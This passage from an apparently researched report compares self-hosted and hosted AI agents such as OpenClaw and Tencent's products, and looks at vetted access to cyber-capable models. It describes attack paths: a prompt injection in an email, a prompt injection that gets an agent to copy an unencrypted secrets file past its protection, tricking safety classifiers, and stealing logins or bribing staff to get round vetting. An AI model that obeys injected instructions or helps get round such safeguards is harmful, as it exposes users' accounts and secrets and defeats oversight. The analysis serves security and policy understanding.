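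People with technical knowledge often skip the precautions too. *SideKernel* (2026), a project to build a sandbox for Macs, includes a survey of 68 people who use coding agents. Most were engineers and a third worked in security, but 35 of the 68 (51.5%) had never used a sandbox. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought it wasn't worth the effort. The survey is too small to give a reliable rate for all engineers, but it suggests that people who know how to use a sandbox won't necessarily use one.

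Approval prompts have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. People who almost always press "yes" may stop reading the prompts, though the figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic used the figure to justify letting Claude Code proceed with fewer approvals, and says the new mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

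### Who uses agents?

Most of the good data on users comes from companies that sell closed agents. Those agents are easier to set up than OpenClaw, so the people who run self-hosted agents are probably even more technical than the users in the figures below.

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, from July to October 2025. They estimated the occupations of 100,000 users from their queries. People in digital technology made up 28% of those who tried the agent, and people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship brought the total to more than 70%.

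But people in digital technology were already 26% of Comet's users, and they were only slightly more likely than the average user to try the browser's agent. Healthcare workers were about a fifth less likely than average to try it, and hospitality workers about a third more likely, though the hospitality group was small. So most of the imbalance arose before anyone had to operate an agent. Comet doesn't require a terminal or an API key, which suggests that making agents easier to install would not be enough to make their users representative of the public. Some people don't need an agent or have never heard of one.

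Yang and colleagues left out business and government accounts, logged-out users, and people who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training. They also covered only desktop computers, so they missed anyone who relies on a phone.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a workplace can help. Among people who had used ChatGPT or OpenAI's agent Codex in the 28 days before 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation and nearly everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and have colleagues who share what they have learned. They are also unusually interested in AI, so support explains only part of the difference.

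Codex started as a tool for programmers, but its use is growing faster among non-developers. OpenAI staff and contractors wrote the study, which does not count other companies' agents. It also treats ChatGPT as a chatbot, even though ChatGPT can do some of an agent's work. The 1% figure therefore understates how many people use agents of any kind.

Evidence on education and income is weaker. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) compared about 888,000 public skills on GitHub with official descriptions of the tasks in 748 American occupations, and scored each occupation by how closely its tasks resembled the skills. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Scores rose with pay in occupations that normally require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell as pay rose in those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues found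 the same pattern in a separate collection of 53,000 skills. They suggest that highly educated professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may prefer not to automate it.

This measures the work that people have written skills for, and is weak evidence of who wrote them. A programmer could have written a skill for accountants that no accountant has used. The sample also leaves out private skills and people who use agents without publishing anything, and it over-represents technically skilled early adopters.

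For individuals, the closest evidence is about AI in general. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that Korean workers with more education and higher incomes were more likely to use generative AI. A worker who uses a chatbot may never run an agent, so the education and income gaps could be larger or smaller for agents.

Differences between countries are much clearer. Among the 100 countries with the most users of Comet's agent, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between national income per person and users per million people, with both on logarithmic scales. The correlation with average years of schooling was 0.75. These are national averages, so they don't show that richer or better-educated people within each country used it more. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) finds a similar link between national income and AI use in general, and shows that electricity,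 internet access and digital skills follow the same pattern. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, where half of the use came from the United States, though such data can't include people who run models on their own machines.

### Does the difficulty protect people?

Shadow assumes in the warning that people who can't use a command line are safer without OpenClaw. This is surely right for some of them, since someone who never installs the program can't leave its control panel open or lose passwords to a malicious skill.

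Installing OpenClaw takes much less skill than running it safely. Chua thinks most of the excitement came from people who knew enough to install it but not enough to run it safely. A difficult installation keeps out beginners but lets this group through, although its members are in real danger. They may even learn a bad habit from the installation, because OpenClaw's official instructions told users to paste a command from a website into the terminal, and the criminals on ClawHub asked their victims to do the same thing.

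An installer that only makes set-up easier makes this worse, because more people will end up with an agent they can't secure. But an installer can also reduce what users need to know. OpenClaw's current installer stops if the network settings would expose the agent without a login. This check protects people who have never heard of the problem, which a warning on Discord could not do.

The difficulty of using agent code is less likely to stop people who mean harm than other people. A thief and a student may both need an afternoon to install an agent, but the thief has more reason to persist because he expects to make money from it. The hacker whom Unit 42 investigated had set up four different agents. Criminals can also pay somebody else to do the work, as buyers of the commercial version of ARTEX presumably did. Krebs on Security (2026) observed in March that agents were making novice hackers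 harder to distinguish from experts, and the ARTEX attacks later that year were consistent with this.

Coding agents are also removing the difficulty itself. In an early example from 2023, the entrepreneur Varun Mayya told Auto-GPT to build an app. By his account, the agent detected that his computer lacked a program called Node, searched for instructions, downloaded the program and started a server while he watched.

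Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests how well coding agents work for people who aren't programmers. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, read and classified by an AI model. The share of sessions spent on operating software, which includes installing and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Among sessions that produced code, the record confirmed success in 34% of those by people in software jobs and 29% of those by people in other jobs.

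Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Users whom the model rated as novices at their task had a confirmed success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for the others. An accountant who is an expert when asking for a program that checks accounts can be a novice when asking for a secure server. Claude Code might well install OpenClaw for that accountant, who wouldn't know to ask whether strangers could reach the control panel.

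The study is limited to people who had already started using Claude Code, and it has inferred occupations for about 70% of sessions. It doesn't show whether the results worked afterwards or how many people used Claude Code to install another agent. Still, the need to type commands correctly is unlikely to remain a barrier when a program can type them.

Developers who want to protect people by making agents difficult to set up could instead make installation easy and dangerous permissions hard to turn on. An installer could let anyone start an agent that reads a calendar, but require several steps before the agent can send email or run commands. These steps would mainly protect people like Kim, who don't want to remove them. An attacker could delete the steps from public code, so stopping attackers would require other measures, such as limits on who can use the strongest models.

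## What changes when an agent runs on a website?

Users can run an agent on a website without installing anything but a browser, because a company runs the harness on its own servers. Users also reach their own accounts through that company, which can protect them, watch them or cut off their access. Developers built the first such sites within weeks of Auto-GPT's release, but these could do very little.

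### AgentGPT and Godmode

In April 2023, Reworkd's *AgentGPT v.0.1.0-beta* described the new AgentGPT site as an attempt at Auto-GPT directly in the browser. The user named an agent and typed a goal, which AgentGPT broke into tasks and worked through. Inquirer Technology recommended it to readers without technical knowledge. But Reworkd was still working on long-term memory, web browsing and ways of interacting with websites and people. *Auto-GPT*, which users downloaded, could already search the internet, write files and run other commands.

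AgentGPT was therefore closer to the first version of BabyAGI, which could plan and write but not act. Given ChaosGPT's instructions, it would have written a plan for destroying humanity but would not have posted any tweets.

It also tended to stop early. In Weights & Biases' *A Fun AutoGPT App*, dated 12 April, an attempt to win a hackathon ended when the agent reached a usage limit. Gizmodo's *If you don't want to go through GitHub* describes getting the agent to design a breakfast cereal from the worst available ingredients, but also reports that the controls were very limited and that the demo eventually shut itself off.

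With Auto-GPT, the user's OpenAI API key stayed in a settings file on their computer. The AgentGPT website asked users for their key, although OpenAI told them not to share it with outside services. Anyone who had the key could spend the user's money, so users had to trust a company they had probably never heard of.

Godmode, another browser agent, appeared on 14 April. Its makers thought the terminal was a poor interface for most people, according to Product Hunt's *Godmode* (2023). Users also needed an OpenAI key and a Google or Twitter login. They typed a goal, Godmode suggested a plan, and they had to respond to each part. Gizmodo's *“God Mode” is less dramatic than it sounds* asked for the best way to peel a banana, and the suggested tasks included researching methods and running experiments to compare them.

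Godmode kept the pauses for approval from Auto-GPT's normal mode and removed only the terminal. A beginner can judge a plain list of tasks more easily than a series of commands, but the list can still be too long. One user told Lonis, Godmode's maker, that a market-research goal had produced a great many tasks, and asked how the site was supposed to work.

### One inbox, two agents

Hosted agents can now do much more, so the differences between them and self-hosted ones matter more. Suppose a parent wants an agent to sort the morning's email, answer routine messages and report anything important from school. When OpenClaw's developers announced version 2.0, they described a similar agent that watches one inbox and sends a Telegram message about homework or an upcoming activity. The parent could run OpenClaw on a home computer with its default settings and a commercial model, or use a hosted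 agent.

The agent first needs access to the mailbox. Email companies can issue a digital key for this, so the parent doesn't have to hand over the password. OpenClaw keeps login details for connected services in files on the computer where it runs, according to its documentation. A company that hosts an agent keeps the key on its own servers, along with its other customers' keys.

When the agent reads the new emails, the harness sends their text to the model. Even with the self-hosted agent, the model's developer receives the emails, and the summary passes through Telegram. The parent can avoid sharing the emails with a model company only by running an open-weight model at home. With the hosted agent, the company running the website can also see the emails, and if it uses another company's model, that company may receive them too.

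Sorting thousands of old newsletters one by one would be slow, so the model might write a short program to move them all. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that by default the gateway's computer runs such commands outside a sandbox and without asking. A bad command could delete the family's photographs. A hosted agent normally runs the program on the company's computers, which don't hold those photographs. Either agent could still delete the emails, because it has permission to change the mailbox.

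The agent then drafts replies. When it runs at home, the parent decides which actions need approval and can read or delete the log. When it runs on a website, the company that runs the site makes most of these decisions. The company can also notice that an agent has started sending hundreds of messages and block the rest. If the home agent sent that many, the email company might notice the messages and the model's developer might notice the requests to the model, but neither would see everything the agent did.

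Either agent could also obey a prompt injection in one of the emails. A host can block a reported attack for all its customers at once. But those customers usually run the same version of the agent with similar settings, so an email that works on one customer's agent will probably work on many others before the host blocks the attack.

The parent can stop the home agent by turning off the computer. On the website, the parent presses a button and relies on the company to stop the agent. In both cases the parent can also cancel the agent's key in the email account's settings. This is the most reliable way to end the agent's access to the mailbox because it doesn't depend on the agent or its host, but it doesn't remove copies of emails the agent has already read.

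| Question | Self-hosted OpenClaw with default settings and a commercial model | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key to the mailbox? | The parent, in a file on the home computer | The host |
| Who can see the emails? | The email company and the model's developer | The email company, the host and, if separate, the model's developer |
| Where does the agent's code run? | On the home computer, outside a sandbox | On the host's computers, usually in a sandbox |
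| Who can keep a log? | The parent; the model's developer, for requests to the model | The host, which decides how much the parent sees |
| Who can block an action? | The parent, by requiring approval; the model's developer, by refusing a request | The host; the parent, where the settings allow it |
| Who can stop the agent? | The parent; the model's developer or email company, by cutting off access | The parent, for this agent; the host, for every customer; the email company, by cutting off access |

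### How much protection does a host provide?

The clearest gain is that users of a hosted agent don't have to install updates, since many people with their own copies of OpenClaw didn't install them. Self-hosted updates were still failing in September, when the release described in OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* added checks to stop an update before a known problem could break the installation. The release also added a clearer way to recover from failed updates.

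A managed sandbox can also help protect the computer, but many attacks misuse email or messaging permissions that the agent needs for its work. Most of the attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried on OpenClaw still worked when it ran inside a sandbox. Customers of a hosted agent also have to trust what the company says about how complete its sandbox is.

Monitoring helps only if the host acts on what it sees, and DeepSeek apparently did not in the hacking campaign that Unit 42 investigated.

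The best evidence on storing everyone's keys in one place comes from Moltbook, the discussion site for agents. A single mistake exposed far more login tokens than an attacker could have collected by breaking into home computers one at a time, and a single repair then protected everyone. A host's customers therefore face fewer small accidents of their own making but a greater risk of one large accident they can't prevent. Nobody has measured which does more harm.

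### QClaw, WorkBuddy and other easy versions

Chinese companies quickly turned OpenClaw into products for people who don't use a terminal. Tencent began testing QClaw in March 2026. DoNews' *QClaw* describes it as an assistant built on OpenClaw that users could install with one click and control through Tencent's messaging apps, WeChat or QQ. QClaw reportedly gained more than a million users in its first week of testing. The Chinese AI company Z.ai also announced a service based on OpenClaw.

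QClaw ran on the user's own Windows or Mac computer and kept data there, but Tencent controlled the service around it. On 24 September Tencent stopped accepting new users and announced that QClaw would shut down on 24 December, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). Users can save their settings, agents' memories and chat records, or move to Tencent's other assistant, WorkBuddy. Backups remain available until 24 March 2027, after which Tencent will delete the data unless the law requires otherwise.

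These terms are fairly generous, but they show that running an agent at home doesn't make its user independent. A person with an ordinary copy of OpenClaw could keep using it if the OpenClaw Foundation closed, but QClaw's users can't do the same, even though the agent runs on their own computers and the project it is based on is free.

WorkBuddy has become much bigger. It isn't based on OpenClaw, though it accepts OpenClaw skills. QbitAI (2026), in *腾讯AI赛马*, traces it to CodeBuddy, a programming assistant made by Tencent's cloud division. The team noticed that non-programmers at Tencent's research institute were using CodeBuddy to find papers and analyse documents, although its interface was meant for developers. Over one weekend in January, a few team members used the same agent to build a simple workspace with selected skills preinstalled. People in human resources, administration and operations,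 including some who had never tried CodeBuddy, were soon using it for reports and data analysis.

By early November, Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work had more than 8 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Tencent could already reach people through WeChat, and ByteDance through its workplace app Lark. The figures come from the companies and don't show how many people let the assistant act on its own. Still, they suggest that a large part of the public will use an agent once someone else handles the terminal and the API keys.

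Price may be another reason. Tencent says WorkBuddy uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million for each daily user. At the $0.30 per million tokens assumed earlier for a cheap model, that would cost about $90 a month per user. WorkBuddy's revenue in its most recent week works out to over $500 million a year, or about $4 a month per daily user. Either Tencent pays much less than the assumed price, perhaps because so much of the text repeats, or it is subsidising the service. If it is subsidising the service, users who come to depend on it may later face higher prices.

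When many people depend on one company's website, a failure there can also affect all of them at once, whereas home installations usually fail at different times. The day after WorkBuddy opened to the public, so many people joined that logins and the service became unreliable, and Tencent had to expand its capacity tenfold, according to DoNews' *WorkBuddy*.

Making an agent easier to use also removes some chances to warn people. Anyone who installed OpenClaw from GitHub in January had a chance to read the maintainers' advice, while QClaw's users could run a ready-made skill from a gallery with one click. But QClaw failed most of the password-theft tests mentioned earlier, so easier installation had not solved OpenClaw's security problems.

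Tencent did introduce a better control for spending. In June, WeChat Pay announced a payment card for agents that was separate from the user's main account, had a spending limit, and required the user to confirm each payment. WorkBuddy was the first agent to support it, for orders from the delivery company Meituan. The spending limit caps losses even if the user confirms payments without reading them.

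Other companies rent out servers with OpenClaw on them, which makes installation easier but leaves most security decisions to the customer. The cloud company E2B publishes a short script for programmers that starts OpenClaw on its machines. One step, according to its description, sets "insecure control UI flags". The control panel requires a token, but if the programmer hasn't chosen one, the script uses "my-gateway-token", which anyone can read in the instructions. The customer's computer is safe because E2B runs the agent on an isolated machine, but the customer's OpenAI key is less safe because the script copies it onto that machine.

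### OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's developers tried to make the self-hosted version as easy to use as a website. In version 2.0, released on 30 August, a new set-up program looks for AI access that the user already has. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the program then checks that the chosen model can answer before saving the choice. The developers also rebuilt the browser app where most people first encounter the agent. The gateway behind the app still runs on a computer that the user or a colleague has to maintain, even though the app may look like a hosted service.

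Some security controls improved. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describes approvals that apply only to the exact request the user saw. If somebody alters a script after the user approves it, OpenClaw asks again. Each conversation can also have its own level of access, from read-only to full. Conversations that began before the update keep their old permissions unless someone changes them, so users who upgraded but kept their existing conversations and settings gained little from this feature.

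The sandbox remained off by default. When a user turns it on, the standard version blocks the agent's commands from accessing the internet and from changing most of the files around them. OpenClaw's developers justify the default by describing the program as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. But trusting the operator doesn't solve prompt injection, where the dangerous instructions come from somebody else.

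OpenClaw 2.0 also stores secrets such as passwords and API keys unencrypted. Its documentation discloses this and says that only the owner's account on the computer can read the file. That keeps out other people who share the machine, but not malicious software running under the owner's account, such as the password-stealing programs that criminals distributed through ClawHub. The developers recommend encrypting the whole disk, which protects a stolen laptop but not one that is switched on and in use.

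The two defaults make each other worse. OpenClaw hides protected secrets from the model, so an attacker can't get one just by asking the agent for it. But a command that runs outside the sandbox under the owner's account can normally read the owner's files, including the file that stores the secrets. A prompt injection that got the agent to copy this file could therefore bypass the protection.

OpenClaw has an optional safeguard that gives the agent's programs a placeholder instead of the real key. When a program contacts a website, a separate part of OpenClaw replaces the placeholder with the key only if the user has approved that website for that key, so an attacker's site would not get the key. The design is sensible, but the safeguard is off by default, and a command that reads the secrets file directly would still bypass it. Users who want stronger storage can keep their secrets in an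 external password manager.

The Register's review criticised the missing encryption and the disabled sandbox, and concluded that the release had made OpenClaw more accessible without making it secure by default. That is fair about those two settings but a little harsh on the release as a whole. Opening the agent to the network without a login had exposed some of the earliest users, and the set-up program now refuses to do it.

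### Sharing an agent with colleagues

Version 2.0 also introduced shared cloud sessions, which let several people follow or take over the same task. OpenClaw's developers had wanted this for themselves, because they used to lose everything the agent had learned about a task when they handed it to a colleague.

OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* warns that anyone who can operate a shared agent can make it do anything it is able to do. If the parent's agent can read the family's bank statements, so can anyone allowed to give it instructions. The controls that show who owns a session help colleagues avoid confusion, but they don't keep sessions private. Even in OpenClaw's incognito mode, whoever runs the gateway can watch sessions as they happen, and the model's developer receives every message.

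This weakness comes from the original design. According to the United Nations University, OpenClaw was built for one user and by default put all conversations into a single shared context, so people sharing an installation could see one another's history, files and API keys. A February security notice in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a related problem that let one user's agent read transcripts of another user's sessions. The developers fixed that flaw in the next release and considered the risk low for people who used OpenClaw alone. OpenClaw's current documentation still treats the roles that limit what each colleague can do as guardrails for collaboration, not as a way to isolate users from one another.

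A company therefore can't safely sell strangers accounts on one ordinary OpenClaw gateway. It must run a separate copy for each customer or build stronger barriers. OpenClaw Enterprise, a free, open-source version announced on 29 September, is meant to provide those barriers. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, says that IT departments in most organisations ban agents like OpenClaw by default because they lack common standards for security and oversight. The new version keeps groups of users apart, separates trusted from untrusted work, and records what agents do. OpenAI started the project and gave it to the OpenClaw Foundation, which has developed it further with the software company Red Hat and NVIDIA.

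An employer runs OpenClaw Enterprise on its own computers, so it takes the place of the host. It holds the keys and the logs, and it can stop every agent at once. Employees give up about as much privacy as they would with a website, but the employer doesn't have to depend on Tencent or OpenAI to keep the service open. When the software was announced, it was suitable only for internal trials, and a full release was planned for later in the year. Most of its advertised security features are still only planned.

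### Agents hosted by the AI laboratories

When OpenAI or Anthropic hosts an agent, the same company supplies the model, the harness and the computers. It can detect an attack in each of the three, but a customer who distrusts the company can't replace any of them. ChatGPT Agent works this way. Anthropic's Claude Cowork began in January 2026 as a desktop product that brought Claude Code's abilities to people who don't write code, and Anthropic later also offered it in the cloud.

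Anthropic sets different defaults for different customers. In August it extended Claude's memory to Cowork in the cloud, so the agent can use what it learned in earlier conversations. Anthropic (2026) turned memory on by default for individuals, including those who pay, and off for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. Individuals can edit or delete what Claude remembers, and Claude leaves topics such as health and beliefs out of its memory unless the user chooses to include them. That month Anthropic also began offering security scans of skills and plug-ins to Enterprise customers, who had to turn them on. An individual who installs a stranger's skill needs a scan at least as much as a company with its own security staff does.

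Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) introduces a way for customers to run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own infrastructure. The customer controls the computers where the code runs, while Anthropic still controls the model. This could suit a business that wants to keep its programs on its own machines. It is little use to the parent with the full inbox, who would have to maintain a server again.

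### Did easier access bring safer defaults?

Hosted agents have safer defaults in one important respect. A beginner doesn't have to secure a control panel, install updates or keep the agent's commands away from personal files, which many OpenClaw users failed to do. For someone who can't maintain a server, a hosted agent from a competent company is probably safer than OpenClaw on a home computer.

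Running the agent on a website mostly protects the user's computer. The agent can have just as much power over email, calendars and other accounts as it would at home, and most of the worst things that could happen to the parent's inbox wouldn't require access to the computer. WeChat Pay's card is a rare example of a company limiting what the agent can do in the outside world while making it easier to use.

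Organisations, which can refuse to buy a product that their security staff dislike, have received the most cautious defaults. Individuals have less bargaining power and usually judge an agent by how quickly it becomes useful, so companies have good commercial reasons to turn features on and leave restrictions off. OpenClaw's developers aren't selling anything, but they also left the sandbox off by default. Since version 2.0 already includes more restricted modes, they could start new users in one and let experienced users switch.

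## Should the most capable agents go only to vetted professionals?

Cautious defaults can protect people from their own agents, but they don't stop someone who wants to use one to attack others. In 2026 the leading AI companies dealt with this mainly through vetted access, which means giving a stronger or less restricted model only to users whose identity or purpose they have checked.

### Four levels of access

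| Level | Example in late 2026 | Who can use it | What limits misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff and selected testers | The company's own security and monitoring |
| Vetted | Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber | Approved security teams and some individuals | Identity checks, stored records, the threat of losing access |
| Public with safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer | Refusals, automatic filters, account bans |
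| Open-weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the hardware, or a company to run it for them | Very little once someone has downloaded it |

These levels restrict access to the model but usually not to the harness. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), approved customers use GPT-6 Cyber through the API or Codex, whose harness is public. Anyone can therefore copy much of the software these customers use, but that doesn't give them access to the model. Publishing a harness does little to weaken vetting as long as the dangerous ability is in a closed model.

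### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic first gave its Mythos models only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. By early June 2026, about 200 organisations had access. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had believed no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable.

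The current pair came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the original Fable 5's classifiers were set to block plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of attacks, as well as ambiguous ones, such as finding flaws in a program, which could come from its owner or a thief. They also blocked some requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who tricks the classifiers will usually get through only with requests in that margin, and so gain nothing dangerous.

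When a classifier intervened, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. At the June launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A security engineer might still run into the classifiers every day, even if a novelist never noticed them.

Outside cybersecurity and biology, the public seems to lose very little. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2 on that test, so outsiders can't tell how much hacking ability the safeguards remove.

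Biologists lost more, because in August Anthropic was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development on Fable, which left researchers with the weaker Opus models. Organisations can now apply for Mythos through a separate life-sciences programme. OpenAI also vets life scientists and asks them to prove their identity, employer and authority to apply.

### Who qualifies for Mythos

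Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and all of them include Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
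| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | 25 | None |

Suppose a woman who maintains a free software library in her spare time wants to use Mythos. She needs a paid account, a passport or similar photo ID, a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie, and a description of her security work. If Anthropic approves her, Mythos can help her work out which of the flaws reported to her are real. She can't use it to develop attack tools, even to test her own library, because that requires Red Team Access.

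A penetration-testing company has to show more, either a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply evidence of recent work. Red teams must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so Anthropic partly relies on their honesty.

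Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

### How OpenAI and Google choose

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Daybreak Red is for organisations, which need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. The spare-time maintainer could therefore use Anthropic's strongest model with relaxed safeguards, but not OpenAI's.

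OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how companies get access. An outside firm, Persona, verifies the business, then OpenAI decides whether the applicant is suitable and for which tier. By default, an approved company can call GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from internet addresses it has registered, so a stolen key is of little use from any other address.

Google puts more weight on timing. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other "high-priority defenders" early access to new models. In October, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that some of them could use Argon with its guardrails removed. According to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026), the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was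 still limited to vetted defenders on 29 October. Twelve days later, Google had opened it to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*), but many organisations need longer than that to install a single update.

Google has also explained less than Anthropic about how it chooses users. Rejected applicants to Anthropic can see what evidence was missing. Google published no selection criteria when it restricted an earlier security model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

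### What defenders did with their head start

The main argument for vetting is that a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous mostly until those flaws are fixed. If defenders get the model first, they can fix the flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

GPT-6 Cyber shows how large the danger and the benefit can be. Bot Mutiny reports figures from OpenAI's own tests. The model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote working attacks for 948 of them. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote 166 working attacks in the same harness, so almost all of the increase came from the model rather than the harness. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated high severity. Mozilla started releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

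The Firefox case is good evidence for vetting because the benefit also reached people without access. Everyone who updates Firefox gets the repairs, including people who would never pass a background check. Google's results are similar. Its models found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world, and agents running on Carbon proved some security guarantees for the code that encrypts Signal messages.

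But defenders have been much slower at fixing flaws than at finding them. CodeConductor's *Claude Mythos Explained*, a software vendor's summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that by 22 May participants in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's separate public count for open-source software listed 1,596 findings in 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6%. Some of the findings were probably only days old, so the final share will be higher. Still, the low share fits volunteers' reports of overflowing inboxes, and it means that much of defenders' head start can pass before they fix what they find.

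Other developers are also catching up, which limits the head start. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests five months after selected defenders got access to Mythos 5. Five months is enough time for a large paid staff to repair a browser, but probably not enough for hospitals that still run old equipment.

### Tracing users and cutting them off

Vetting also makes it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent's actions. Shambaugh could not identify MJ Rathbun's operator because nobody had checked the operator's identity. If an approved Mythos user did something similar, Anthropic would have a name, an ID check and a month of records.

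Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its rules. This is an advantage over ARTEX, whose developer could not recall the copies. But restricting access affects only future requests. An attacker who has already used Mythos to write a working exploit keeps it after losing the account.

A criminal could get round the checks by stealing an approved user's login, bribing an employee of an approved firm, or setting up a plausible company and waiting a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have clearly thought about stolen logins, hence the hardware keys and Anthropic's rule that customers replace their API keys at least every seven days. A dishonest employee is harder to stop, because the requests come from the approved firm's offices and look like normal work. There seems to be no public count of how often anyone has fooled the vetting, so we can't judge how well it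 works.

Attackers also have little reason to fool the vetting if they have easier alternatives. The ARTEX attackers mostly used cheap DeepSeek models and had no need to impersonate a security company. For a group like that, vetting matters only if the restricted model can do something valuable that open-weight models can't yet.

### Who gets left out

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting the model is practical but objects to how the benefits are distributed. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have GPT-6 Cyber. Large companies like these depend on open-source projects whose maintainers have no security budget, and those maintainers will be targets when similar models become widely available.

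Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access and has announced grants for patching flaws in widely used projects and for automating repairs in ways that other projects can copy. However, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes starting with a small number of larger grants, so most maintainers won't receive one at first. Access alone may also be the wrong kind of help, because a volunteer with 200 unread reports needs people to share the work more than a tool that finds more flaws.

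Most small businesses have no security staff who could apply. They could hire a security firm, but approval covers only the firm's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves its services for clients. With that second approval, the firm's staff review the work before delivering it, and the client never uses Mythos directly. This is a sensible compromise, because a dentist's office can get its server repaired without running a hacking agent itself. OpenAI bars approved customers from using Daybreak for clients and refers them to a separate partner programme.

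The gap between countries is harder to measure. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the organisations that joined in June were based in 15 countries, and that Anthropic declined to name them. A Glasswing expansion of that size leaves out most of the world. The requirements also favour rich countries, because a water company in a poor country is less likely to have security certificates, background checks for its staff or money for tokens. Anthropic also reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, so a foreign power company would have to let US officials see which of its systems it wants to test.

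Shared repairs reduce this unfairness but don't remove it. The water company benefits when someone fixes Linux, but nobody in California is likely to check the billing system that a local contractor wrote for the company.

Independent researchers can use Mythos for defensive work, but they can't use the normal application at either Anthropic or OpenAI to get permission to write attack tools. That is a serious loss, because much security research consists of showing that an attack works. A more generous rule could let a known researcher write an exploit for one named program, with its owner's consent, inside a sandbox that the model company controls.

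### Companies that choose their own customers

Lambert and Xu object that OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming a duopoly. They complain about prices and about Anthropic deciding to make its most advanced model less capable when customers used it to improve somebody else's model. They see open-weight models as the only counterweight for universities and small firms.

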